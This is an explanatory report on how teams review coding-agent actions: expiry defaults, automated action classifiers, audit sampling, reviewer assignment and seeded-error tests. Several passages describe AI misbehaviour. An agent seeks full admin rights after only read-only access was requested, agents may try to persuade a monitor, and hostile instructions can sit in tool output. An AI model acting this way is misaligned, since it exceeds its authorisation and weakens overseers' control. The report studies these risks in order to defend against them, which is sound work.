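### What to do with an expired action

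The team has to choose in advance what happens when a window closes without a decision. It can reject the action, allow it, escalate it to someone else or extend the window. No experiment appears to have compared these defaults, so the team has to judge each one by its drawbacks and by how people are likely to respond to it.

Allowing an unread action has an expected loss of V. If the team rejects the action instead, it loses whatever it costs to go without the change or get it later. The configuration change in the one-hour example has a V of $100, so if keeping the old setting overnight would cost the company $300, the team should let the change through. The migration has a V of $2,000, and few migrations are urgent enough for a delay to cost that much.

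A partly finished review changes the expected loss, which falls to about $740 after 20 minutes on a migration with a τ of 20 minutes. But the reviewer may have run out of time because something looked wrong, and then the remaining risk could be higher than when she began. She should be able to stop the action with one click while she investigates.

**Rejecting** actions when their review window expires makes sense if they could do serious or permanent harm and doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing can be unsafe, since rejecting a security fix leaves the vulnerability open. This default also lets a reviewer ignore a tedious action until it expires, without giving the agent's user a reason. The user then submits it again, and any time the reviewer had already spent on it may be wasted. GitHub rejects jobs that nobody approves within 30 days, but most teams will have noticed the missing deployment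 well before then.

**Allow** is the riskiest default because reviewers put off the actions that are hard to check, so a parallel rewrite is more likely to go through unread than a one-line change. Anyone who wanted to get a bad action past the reviewers could also submit it behind fifty harmless ones and wait for the window to expire. Respondents in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* strongly opposed giving up review, but accepted committing code first and reviewing it later under some conditions. Sensible conditions would be that the action can do little harm, is easy to undo and is actually reviewed afterwards.

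Someone also has to be accountable for the actions that go through. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. If an engineer ships risky changes without requesting human review, the company has a person review that engineer's changes until their record improves.

Managers may like this default because it makes review look faster, which is a bad reason to choose it. In the Harvard economists' model, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and 341.4% if review speeds up as quickly as coding. Woodruff expects figures like these to pressure companies to shorten review, and warns that better tests and automatic approval would look the same on a dashboard. The team's log should therefore mark these actions as "expired unread".

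**Escalate** fits an urgent action that could do harm, such as a repair to a payment system during an outage. It makes it easy for the first reviewer to hand off difficult work, and it needs a second reviewer who knows the code and has time. If that person is the senior engineer who looks at changes once a week, escalation only moves the action to a slower queue. A team that uses this default should keep some of the second reviewer's day free for it and decide what happens if she doesn't answer either.

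**Extending** the window makes sense when a reviewer has started and can say what she still needs to check. Otherwise, an extension encourages her to put the work off, and the change becomes outdated as other people edit the same files, so part of the review may no longer apply. One extension, with a written reason, is a reasonable limit.

If the windows for the four example actions expire, a team might allow the configuration change, give the dependency upgrade one extension before rejecting it, and escalate the migration before rejecting it. It would reject the parallel rewrite, which can wait until a reviewer has a free afternoon.

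No default makes up for a shortage of reviewers. If six actions arrive each hour and each takes 12 minutes to review, one reviewer can handle five an hour, so about 40 will expire in a 40-hour week. If the default is to allow expired actions, those 40 will go through unread because the reviewer didn't get to them. The team would do better to choose which actions go unreviewed.

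## Choosing which actions a person reviews at all

If an agent takes 10,000 actions a month and the team has 50 hours to review them, reviewers have 18 seconds per action, which is only enough to check the simplest changes. At 15 minutes each, they can check 200 actions, or 2%, so the team needs a way to choose which 200 to review.

A review system can select actions for a person to check in three ways. An *automated filter* examines each action and passes it, blocks it or refers it to a person. *Targeted selection* ranks actions by a score, such as expected loss or a classifier's suspicion score, and sends people the highest-ranked ones. *Random sampling* gives every action a known chance of review, however harmless it looks.

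Only a filter is practical to run on every action, but nobody sees the errors it lets through. Targeting review by a risk score finds more errors per hour than random sampling if the score predicts errors reasonably well, but it keeps missing the kinds of error that the score rates as safe. Although random sampling finds few errors when errors are rare, it can find any kind that a reviewer can recognise. A team can therefore use it to estimate how many errors the filter and the score miss.

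### What the filters in coding agents check

Claude Code's automatic mode sends only some actions to its classifier, which is a language model. According to Anthropic, the agent can freely use tools that change nothing, such as file search. It can also edit files inside the project, because the user can review and reverse those edits later. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

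The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' output. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. It leaves out the output because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. In Anthropic's tests, including both also made the classifier worse at judging whether an agent had overstepped its instructions.

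OpenAI made a different choice for its coding agent, Codex. In *Auto-review*, the reviewing model also sees the agent's visible updates and relevant tool output. It judges only actions that need permission to leave the *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach.

Both filters are meant to stop serious or irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, searching for passwords, weakening security or destroying files. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the classifier blocked the agent when it tried to get a role with full administrative control.

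The decision can depend on what the user asked for. In Anthropic's configuration guide, a few rules always apply, including one against sending data outside, but a user can override others by asking for the exact action. For example, a user who wants the agent to overwrite a branch's history has to ask for that, because a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise it.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three blocks in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

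### What the filters leave for people

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 of them inside the sandbox, where the filter doesn't review actions. The filter reviewed the other 720, approving 713 and blocking seven. After being blocked, the agent found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three. Without the filter, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

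Those three cases show almost nothing about the other 9,997. The filter missed 9.7% of the synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

These filters also judge mainly whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it, not whether the work is correct. The parallel rewrite (Action D) is an edit inside the project, so Claude Code would let the agent make it without consulting the classifier. If a user explicitly asks for a database migration (Action C), the classifier may well allow it, but the script could still split customers' names in the wrong place. Somebody still has to review the code, and one team at Adobe runs its agent in automatic mode and has engineers review the finished pull requests.

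A team can also require human approval for particular actions. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule makes the agent request approval for a chosen type of command even in automatic mode. This is safer than relying on the defaults, which change. Anthropic's original article listed pushing code directly to the main branch among the actions the classifier blocked, but the current guide lists it as allowed by default.

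Questions about what the user meant are worth referring to the user. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. The user knows what she asked for, so she can often settle such questions in seconds, if they are rare enough that she still reads them.

### Targeted checks and random checks

Claude Code's classifier works in two steps, and the step at which it clears an action can serve as a suspicion score. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons about the same evidence and decides whether to block it. The quick check alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases of overstepping. With both checks, those rates were 0.4% and 17%, as reported earlier.

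Suppose a team's filter has these error rates and 100 of its agent's 10,000 actions are bad.

| What the filter did | Actions | Bad actions | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked after both checks | 123 | 83 | 2 in 3 |
| Flagged by the quick check, cleared by the slower one | 812 | 10 | 1 in 78 |
| Cleared by the quick check | 9,065 | 7 | 1 in 1,370 |

The filter has already stopped the actions in the top row, so reviewing them would mainly correct false alarms. If the team spends its 200 reviews on the middle row, those reviews will include two or three bad actions on average. If it picks 200 actions at random from everything the filter passed, the reviews will include about one bad action every three months. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the difference between 6.6% and 17% comes from only about five of Anthropic's 52 cases.

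If the team used only targeted reviews, no one would review the bottom row, so reviewers would miss any new kind of error that the quick check didn't recognise. If the team moved 40 of its 200 reviews to random picks from the bottom row, it would catch about one fewer bad action every two months. The team should also pick at random within the middle row, so that it can estimate how many bad actions it misses in both groups.

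Random checks also make it harder to predict which actions will be reviewed and give every type of action some chance of being checked, which matters if an agent adapts to what reviewers check. Researchers study how to use a limited audit budget on work from models they do not trust. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends reserving some decisions for people, partly so they keep the skills they need for oversight.

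Software should make the random picks, because a reviewer who chooses for herself will tend to pick actions that look interesting or quick. If the aim is only to estimate the error rate, she can check the picked actions after they take effect, when the queue is short. Checking them later delays nobody, but it may be too late to stop any harm.

Reviewing the actions a filter is least sure about isn't always the best use of people's time. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies social networks, where people can review only a tiny share of posts. Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million posts per reviewer. A common approach is to remove posts that score above one threshold, keep those below another and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng show that this can waste reviewers' time on borderline posts when the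 score doesn't show how much posts of the same type vary.

The same problem can arise with an agent. Suppose each change it makes to a web page's colours is equally likely to raise or lower sales by $4, while each refund it issues saves $50 in 199 cases out of 200 and loses $5,000 in the other. The colour changes are borderline because they break even on average, while the refunds are worth allowing on average. Yet a reviewer who catches every error prevents an average loss of $25 per refund and only $2 per colour change, so she should check the refunds.

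### How many random checks it takes

If a share p of actions is bad and a reviewer catches a share d of the bad ones she sees, each random review finds a bad action with probability pd. The chance that n reviews find none is (1 − pd)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching at least one, this has to be 5% or less, which gives

n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − pd).

If 1% of actions are bad and reviewers never miss one, they need to review 299 randomly chosen actions for a 95% chance of catching at least one bad action. If they miss half of the bad actions, they need to review 598. At the 13.6% catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's study, they would need to review 2,202. The number needed is roughly 3/(pd), where p is the share of actions that are bad and d is the share of those that reviewers catch.

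The formula assumes that the team draws from a very large number of actions. If there are only 1,000 actions and exactly ten are bad, about 258 perfect reviews are enough. The formula also assumes that the team picks each action separately. If the agent's errors cluster in a few long runs, checking 299 actions from three runs shows much less than checking 299 from the whole month.

The same arithmetic limits what a team can conclude when its reviews find no bad actions. If reviewers never miss a bad action, 299 clean reviews let the team be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of actions are bad. If they miss half of the bad actions, the team needs 598 clean reviews for the same confidence. In the example, 1% of the 9,877 actions that passed the filter is nearly 100, but only 17 are bad. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of those 17, the team would need about 1,600 random reviews,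 which would take its entire review budget for eight months. Random checks can therefore expose a filter that is failing badly, but they are a very slow way to confirm that a filter is working well.

### When fewer, longer reviews find more

A review that catches every error finds as many as two reviews that each miss half, so it is the better choice if it takes less than twice as long as one of them. On the simplest detection curve, no review catches every error and the early minutes always catch the most, so many quick reviews would find more errors than a few long ones. If each review also needs start-up time, a few long reviews can find more.

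Suppose τ is 20 minutes and start-up again takes five minutes per action. The table shows what it takes for a 95% chance of catching at least one bad action when 1% of actions are bad.

| Time per review, including start-up | Errors caught | Reviews needed | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 5% | 6,141 | 614 |
| 18 minutes | 48% | 626 | 188 |
| 45 minutes | 86% | 345 | 259 |

Six-minute reviews take more than three times as many total hours as 18-minute ones to get the same result, because the reviewer spends most of each short review working out what she is looking at. Forty-five minutes is too long for this purpose, since she would do better to move on to another action. But if she has to decide whether a particular migration is safe, she needs to finish reviewing that migration rather than check a different one.

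Quick reviews have another weakness that doing more of them can't fix. If a fault shows only when somebody runs the program on real data, and that takes half an hour to set up, six-minute reviews will never find it. The team could do thousands of them and see no sign of the fault.

### Matching actions to reviewers

A team with several reviewers also has to decide who should check each action. In *learning to defer*, a branch of machine learning, software learns from past decisions whether to handle a case itself or send it to a person. Many earlier methods chose the best decision-maker for each case separately, so if one person was best at everything, they would send her every case.

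*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) limits how many cases each person can take. One model estimates how likely a case is to be fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. Both give more weight to costlier mistakes. A third program then searches for the best way to assign a whole batch of cases, such as a day's worth, within everyone's limits.

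Reviewers need to be assigned with the whole batch in view, because the best reviewer for one action may be needed more on another. Suppose a senior reviewer would catch 90% of the errors in the migration and 80% of those in the parallel rewrite, while a junior colleague would catch 85% and 40%. Each has time for one action, and the expected loss without review is $2,000 for the migration and $400 for the rewrite. If the senior reviewer takes the migration and her colleague takes the rewrite, together they prevent an expected $1,960 of loss. If they swap, they prevent $2,020, because her colleague catches nearly as many of the migration's errors as she does but only half as many of the rewrite's.

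Alves and colleagues tested their method on synthetic bank account applications. A classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts shared the suspicious ones about equally. The six scenarios differed in the number of cases and the relative cost of rejecting an honest customer. The method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the main rival method in five scenarios, but in the sixth it was not clearly better than assigning cases at random.

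In one of the middle-cost scenarios, the mistakes in every 100 cases cost as much as 4.58 missed frauds when the classifier worked alone, 4.0 when cases were assigned at random and 3.4 with the new method. About half the improvement came from involving the analysts at all. The method learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst, far more than most teams reviewing agents will have. A small team could instead list who catches which kinds of seeded error and set a daily limit for each person.

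This kind of assignment can make the best reviewers look worse, because they get the hardest cases. Alves and colleagues suggest periodically giving all reviewers randomly chosen cases, so that a manager can compare them fairly and the software can track how they have changed.

### Newer methods for tired reviewers and long queues

Later work relaxes some of the 2024 paper's assumptions. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that learning which of several people to trust can make the classifier itself less accurate, and proposes a training method to prevent this. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang and Montreuil, 2026) allows for people whose availability and reliability change over time.

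*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for reviewer fatigue when deciding which cases to send to a person. Its simulated reviewer improves briefly while warming up, then gets worse with each case. Software that tracked the reviewer's workload was more accurate than earlier methods on four sets of images, whatever share of the cases it handled itself. But the researchers trained and tested the software on the same general pattern of fatigue, so the result doesn't show how well it would work with real people.

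Fatigue can also change what share of actions a filter should refer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* counted letting through the most dangerous actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so it was best to refer almost everything to a reviewer who never tired. With the tiring reviewer described earlier, the safest share to refer was 64% to 72%, depending on her capacity.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, October 2026) accounts for the queue of cases awaiting review. Its software refers a case only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of delaying later cases. In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, a review cost 0.25 and each waiting case cost 0.03 per period. With those values, a case with less than about a 31% chance of error is never worth referring, even if no other cases are waiting, and the cutoff rises as the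 queue grows. The cutoff is much lower when errors cost more. If a wrong migration costs $40,000 and a review costs $100 including the delay, any migration with more than a 0.25% chance of error should go to a reviewer.

This rule requires an estimate of how often the software is wrong, but only the cases it refers to a person provide data for that estimate. If a few early reviews happen to go well, the software may start accepting every similar case, and no further reviews would show that its estimated error rate was too low. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the worst plausible accuracy until enough reviews come back. Lykouris and Weng instead send some posts to reviewers mainly to collect data for the software, with no more than one such post waiting at a time.

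To test their approach, Saketos and colleagues had small language models answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement among the answers as a measure of confidence. On medical questions, one model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. Software that trusted the level of agreement without adjusting it had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on those questions as the best version that learned from reviews.

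The experiments assume that the expert is always right. If reviewers miss errors, the agent will look more reliable than it is, and the software will refer too few of its actions to a person. More reviews of the same quality won't correct the estimate of the agent's reliability.

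## Making actions easier to check

The parallel rewrite (Action D) got none of the reviewer's hour because its τ is 60 minutes. The team can lower τ instead of finding her more time. On the simplest detection curve, the catch rate depends on review time divided by τ, so halving τ catches as many errors as doubling the review time, without making anyone wait longer.

### Why the cost of checking matters

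*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* bases its review advice on the principle that checking an action must be less of a burden on the reviewer than accepting it uncritically. Accepting takes one click, so checking can't meet this standard on effort alone. The principle makes more sense if the burden of accepting includes the harm a missed error would do her, and the burden of checking includes tasks such as getting access to a test database. If checking is still the greater burden, skimming is the rational choice even for a reviewer who means to be careful, and reminding her to pay attention won't change that.

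*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) provides the main evidence, from five experiments with 731 people. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, they accepted wrong answers about equally often whether or not the AI explained itself. On harder mazes, where an explanation saved more effort, they accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI gave one. They accepted fewer still when the explanations were easier to check or when they were paid more for correct answers.

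*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* rates its other support for the principle as weaker, including a research review which found that explanations rarely helped a person and an AI outperform either one alone, unless they helped the person verify the answer. Its caution about applying older findings to agents also applies here, because anyone can check a solution to a maze by tracing the path, but an agent may edit a dozen files over several hours. The principle is a sensible guide to design, but nobody knows how many more errors it would help reviewers of agents catch.

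### Smaller changes and a written specification

Agents tend to write more code than a task needs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Position* that agents' solutions to a standard set of programming tasks were consistently longer than the reference solutions. A team can tell its agent to write only what was requested and to keep tidying separate from changes in behaviour. For the parallel rewrite, one pull request could reorganise the code without changing what it does, and a second could make it run in parallel. The reviewer would then need to reason about timing in perhaps 40 lines instead of 150.

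The evidence that splitting a change into parts helps is indirect. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept code revisions. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) found that AI reviewers were also worse at catching bugs in larger and more mixed pull requests. Neither result comes from splitting the same change into parts. Someone still has to judge whether the parts work together, as with the three-part migration whose fault didn't show in any one part.

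A written specification can help a reviewer catch errors they might otherwise never recognise. In the sales-report example, the reviewer spent most of an afternoon working out which average the finance department wanted. If finance had written down that the figure should average all orders equally, she could have checked the report's formula against that sentence. A specification therefore raises the ceiling of the detection curve as well as lowering τ.

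A specification also makes omissions easier to find, because a code change shows only what the agent did. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026) tested this on AI reviewers. When one small model saw only the code change, it accepted all nine changes that left out something required. On 15 artificial examples, naming the missing item raised the share that GPT-4.1 caught from 53% to 100%, but the researchers knew what to name because they had created the omissions. On real runs, similar evidence helped the AI reviewers catch more omissions but also made them reject more good changes. Giving them the agent's full log did not produce the best balance between the two for any of the six reviewers. Human reviewers may respond differently.

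Software can do part of the comparison. Maddila, Rashik and colleagues (2026), in *From Code Review to Code Critique*, describe a system at Meta that uses sources such as a developer's conversation with the agent to infer what the developer wanted. It separately summarises what the code change does, then scores the gap between the two from 0 to 100. On 118 test changes, its scores differed from people's by about ten points on average.

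The gap narrowed by 5.8 points more from one version to the next for developers who saw their score than for those who did not. But the developers who saw it had chosen to use the page that displayed it, so they may already have been more careful. A low score also shows only that the agent did what the developer asked, and a person has to decide whether the request was right.

### Tests the agent did not choose alone

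If an agent writes both a program and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both. An agent that wrongly thinks refunded charges belong in a total will write a test that expects them there, and the program will pass. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests are not independent evidence and give the reviewer a second thing to check.

Many reviewers say they already discount these tests. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners what most often convinces them that they have checked a pull request enough to approve it. For code written by people, 41.0% chose tests that cover the risky behaviour and 28.5% chose their own reasoning through the critical cases. For code written by AI, 23.8% chose tests and 55.2% chose their own reasoning. These are self-reports, and reviewers may be less thorough when busy. Reasoning through the cases is slow, so tests that reviewers could trust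 would save them a lot of time.

To get such tests, someone other than the agent can list the cases before seeing the code, and the agent can then write the tests from that list. For the parallel rewrite, the team can use the old program as an independent check. It can run both versions on several thousand photographs and check that the results match, then repeat the run with a tool that makes the parallel parts take turns in different orders. The reviewer still has to judge whether there are enough unusual photographs and whether the tool tried the orders that matter.

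Running fewer tests can make checking seem like less work than it is. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of testing only the parts of a program near the edited files. If the agent changed a data format that other parts share, the fault may be in a part that is no longer tested.

### Evidence linked to each claim

To check an agent's work, a reviewer needs evidence that could show it is wrong, not just the agent's explanation of why it should be right. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends starting with the claims whose failure would matter most and asking what could disprove each one. If the agent claims that a program retries a failed upload at most three times, a useful test would make every upload fail and let the reviewer count the attempts. A paragraph about the retry logic would only give her more to read. If each claim links to its evidence, she can spend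 her time judging whether the evidence supports the claim and whether the agent has left any claims out.

Meta's system also highlights the places in a change that most need a person's attention, but this is less reliable. Across 208 changes with a known problem, at least one of its top five findings was at the site of a real defect only about 10% of the time, compared with 3% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer, so a person who read only the highlighted code would miss most of the defects.

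*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies by Microsoft researchers on how to present an agent's work. In each study, 12 employees of a large technology company checked what an agent had done on the web.

In the first study, participants ran the agent on several tasks at once, with a display that listed and summarised its steps. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three reached the right answer. Most participants found the display too long or repetitive.

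The second study tried three shorter displays on tasks that the agent had already finished: a flowchart of its steps, a written answer with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements followed by the assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked answer and 65% with the checklist. The checklist also took the longest to use. Each display came with different tasks, so this is only a rough comparison. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

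For the third study, the researchers linked each checklist item to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary display. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
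| Average time when they missed it | 252 seconds | 234 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed it (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new interface had no meaningful effect on accuracy, which differed by two judgements out of 48. The study's figures imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the difference came from two correct answers they rejected with the ordinary display. The new interface saved some time, but participants who missed an error with it were more confident that the answer was right. Its green ticks may have contributed to this confidence, because the interface marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's log did, even if the log was wrong.

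With the ordinary display, people who missed an error spent almost as long looking as people who found one, so a manager who saw only the review times could not have told the two groups apart. The study's soft limit of five minutes, after which a timer turned red, probably made the times more alike.

With only 12 participants, the time saved could also be due to chance, and the rise in confidence is only slightly larger than chance would explain. Participants could search the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the interface's benefit. But the researchers prepared the links and highlights by hand, and software might do this less well.

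### Trial runs, plans and proofs

A preview lets the reviewer look at a result instead of reading about it. In the first Microsoft study, one participant added side dishes to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A picture of the cart beside the approval button would have made the mistake easy to spot, as long as the participant knew what should be in the cart. Wang and colleagues recommend visual previews, especially for people who don't read code, but they didn't test them.

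For a database migration (Action C), the team can run the script on a recent copy of the data, reverse the changes, and compare the result with the original records. The reviewer can also check names the script is likely to split wrongly, such as "Ludwig van Beethoven" or a customer with only one name. She still has to judge whether the copy resembles the live database and whether reversing the script would preserve orders customers placed after it ran. The team must also cut the copy off from outside services, because deleting the copy won't undo any emails the trial sends to customers.

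Reviewing an agent's plan can remove the need for some later checks. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, and a plan is usually much shorter than the work that follows. For the parallel rewrite, the reviewer could ask the agent to give each part of the program its own photographs, so that no two parts share data. The finished code would then have fewer places to check for timing faults.

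A sensible plan can still lead to a wrong result. Participants in the Microsoft studies pointed to reasonable steps when they accepted wrong answers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* also cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust. Agents also make choices that no one foresaw when planning. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. A reviewer who has approved a plan therefore still needs a list of the assumptions the agent made while carrying it out.

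A machine-checked proof is the strongest evidence for a property that can be stated formally. Software checks every step, so the reviewer doesn't have to read the proof. She still has to judge whether the statement is the one the team needs and whether its assumptions hold in the real system.

Suppose an agent proves that no two parts of a stock-counting program write to the same record at the same moment. Two parts could still both read a count of ten, subtract one, and then write nine, one after the other. The program would then have recorded one sale instead of two, even though the proof is correct. The team should have asked for a proof that the final count equals the starting count minus the number of items sold. For the sales report, a proof would be no use until finance had decided which average it wanted.

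### What an easier check is worth

Suppose a simpler design and a comparison with the old program cut τ for the parallel rewrite from 60 minutes to 15. If everything else in the one-hour example stays the same, the allocation formula now gives the rewrite about nine minutes of review.

| τ for the parallel rewrite | A | B | C | D | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 3 | 13 | 44 | 0 | $2,150 |
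| 15 minutes | 2 | 10 | 38 | 9 | $2,210 |

In those nine minutes, the reviewer catches about 45% of the errors in the rewrite, which prevents about $180 of loss. But taking those minutes from the other three actions adds about $115 of loss there, so the net gain is about $66.

That $66 has to cover preparing the evidence, and it pays for 33 minutes of an engineer's time if that time costs $2 a minute. If the reviewer prepares the evidence during her own hour, it must take her less than about four minutes, or she would do better to spend the whole hour reviewing.

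Software can prepare some kinds of evidence much faster. The simpler version of Meta's tool for inferring a developer's intent took 23 seconds and about 8,000 tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes) per change. A more elaborate version took 52 seconds and about 52,000 tokens, and was only slightly more accurate. But Maddila and colleagues did not measure how much either version lowers τ, and the cut from 60 minutes to 15 is only an illustration.

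The evidence is worth more if the team can reuse it. A script that compares the old and new programs might take five hours and $600 to write, and would pay for itself by the tenth similar rewrite. The evidence is also worth more when the stakes are higher. If the expected loss from the rewrite were $4,000 instead of $400, the same cut in τ would prevent about $1,850 more loss within the hour.

The gain from lowering τ is also larger if the team can pay for more review at $2 a minute and keeps reviewing until another minute would prevent less than $2 of loss. Lowering τ then saves 33 minutes of review and prevents about $90 more loss, for a total benefit of about $157.

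A team that drops the second reviewer because checks have become easier still has reason to check a sample of the changes that look safe. Meta let some developers merge their own changes without a colleague's review beforehand if they attested that the changes were correct and Meta's system found few warning signs. Maddila and colleagues report that nobody had traced a defect to these changes, but developers later reversed 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The difference may not mean much, because the rates are low and the developers who merged their own changes had opted in.

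## Testing whether the review works and adjusting the windows

Suppose the team tries a simpler design for the parallel rewrite (Action D), hoping to cut τ from 60 minutes to 15. To check whether it worked, the team can plant one error in each of 40 similar rewrites and give reviewers 15 minutes for each. Reviewers should catch about 25 of the errors if τ is now 15 minutes, and about nine if it is still 60.

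The same acceptance test works for any action that people review. The team first writes down the catch rate the detection curve predicts for the review time it has set. It then plants errors in each combination of risk tier and difficulty band, and records how many the reviewers catch and how long they spend. The review times below come from the everyday table with λ at $10 a minute, and the results are invented.

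| Action | Assumed τ | Review time | Predicted catch rate | Errors caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one setting | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 45% | 19 of 40 (48%) | 33% to 63% |
| B: dependency upgrade | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 53% | 14 of 40 (35%) | 22% to 50% |
| C: database migration | 20 minutes | 45 minutes | 89% | 33 of 40 (83%) | 68% to 91% |
| D: simplified parallel rewrite | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 63% | 24 of 40 (60%) | 45% to 74% |

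If reviewers use all their allotted time, this test takes 52 hours, so a team with 50 hours of review time a month would have to spread it over several months.

### What 14 catches out of 40 can decide

The interval for the upgrades is the range of true catch rates that are reasonably consistent with 14 catches. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of planted errors and z = 1.96, its two ends are

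(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The predicted 53% lies just above this range, so the team was probably too optimistic about upgrades. But the team tested four kinds of action, and even if all four predictions were right, there would be nearly a one-in-five chance of at least one falling outside its range. The team should plant another 40 errors in upgrades before making any large changes.

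Fourteen catches are enough to reject a claim that reviewers stop two-thirds of the errors in upgrades, but too few to distinguish a true catch rate of 25% from one of 45%. On the simplest curve, τ could be anywhere from 21 to 60 minutes. Estimating the catch rate to within five percentage points would take about 350 planted errors.

If the team requires a minimum catch rate, it should decide in advance what counts as a pass. With a minimum of 50% and 40 planted errors, the whole confidence interval is above the minimum if reviewers catch 27 or more, and below it if they catch 13 or fewer. If they catch 14 to 26, the interval includes the minimum and the team needs more data.

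How long reviewers spent helps explain a low catch rate. If they used all 15 minutes, either τ is longer than 20 minutes or they can't recognise some of the errors. If they stopped after about nine minutes, the assumed curve predicts a catch rate of 36%, so τ may be right and the reviewers are finishing too soon.

Telling some reviewers to expect an error can also help show why reviewers miss errors. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, compares a neutral condition with an explicit request for an audit. A team could tell a random half of its reviewers that a particular upgrade may contain a planted fault. If that half catches 75% of the planted faults and the other half catches 35%, the reviewers can find these errors but usually don't expect any. If both halves catch 35%, they need more time, better evidence or a colleague who knows the library.

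### Planting errors safely and fairly

Many airports test baggage screeners this way during ordinary work. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests on 728 screeners at one European airport. The system added a fake threat to 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew about the tests. When they reported a threat, they learned immediately whether it was fake, and if it was, they examined the bag again without it.

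To test the review of an agent's work, the team can copy an action it has already checked, add one fault and send the copy to a reviewer. Software must discard the copy whatever the reviewer decides, because a person may forget to. The team must also keep the copy where deployment tools and other agents can't reach it, or someone could build on it before the review ends. Anthropic's experiment was safe because it changed only the text of the prompt.

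Reviewers should know that the team plants errors, but not when. Once a reviewer has decided, the team can tell her whether the error was planted. If it was not, the message should prompt her to investigate, with wording such as "Not a test: please investigate." Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted threat.

If the errors a team plants to test its reviewers are unfair, the catch rate will be misleading. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests whether AI models notice realistic flaws that researchers put into published machine-learning experiment designs. To check each flaw, people compared the original and altered designs side by side and chose the sounder one. They were then told what the flaw was and judged whether it was fair and consequential. Two engineers who won't take part in the review could check a team's planted errors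 in the same way.

Some of the errors should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes 100 errors planted in ten scientific papers, some made by deleting text. One deleted sentence explained how the study had calculated its main measure. For a database migration, the team could delete the step that converts the records of customers who have only one name.

The agent's own past mistakes are the best guide to realistic errors. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing a checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on independently planted flaws. If reviewers miss 75% of the agent's old mistakes and 60% of the invented ones, the ratio is 1.25, which suggests that the invented errors are too easy to catch. Ghanem also includes matching examples without flaws to reveal false alarms.

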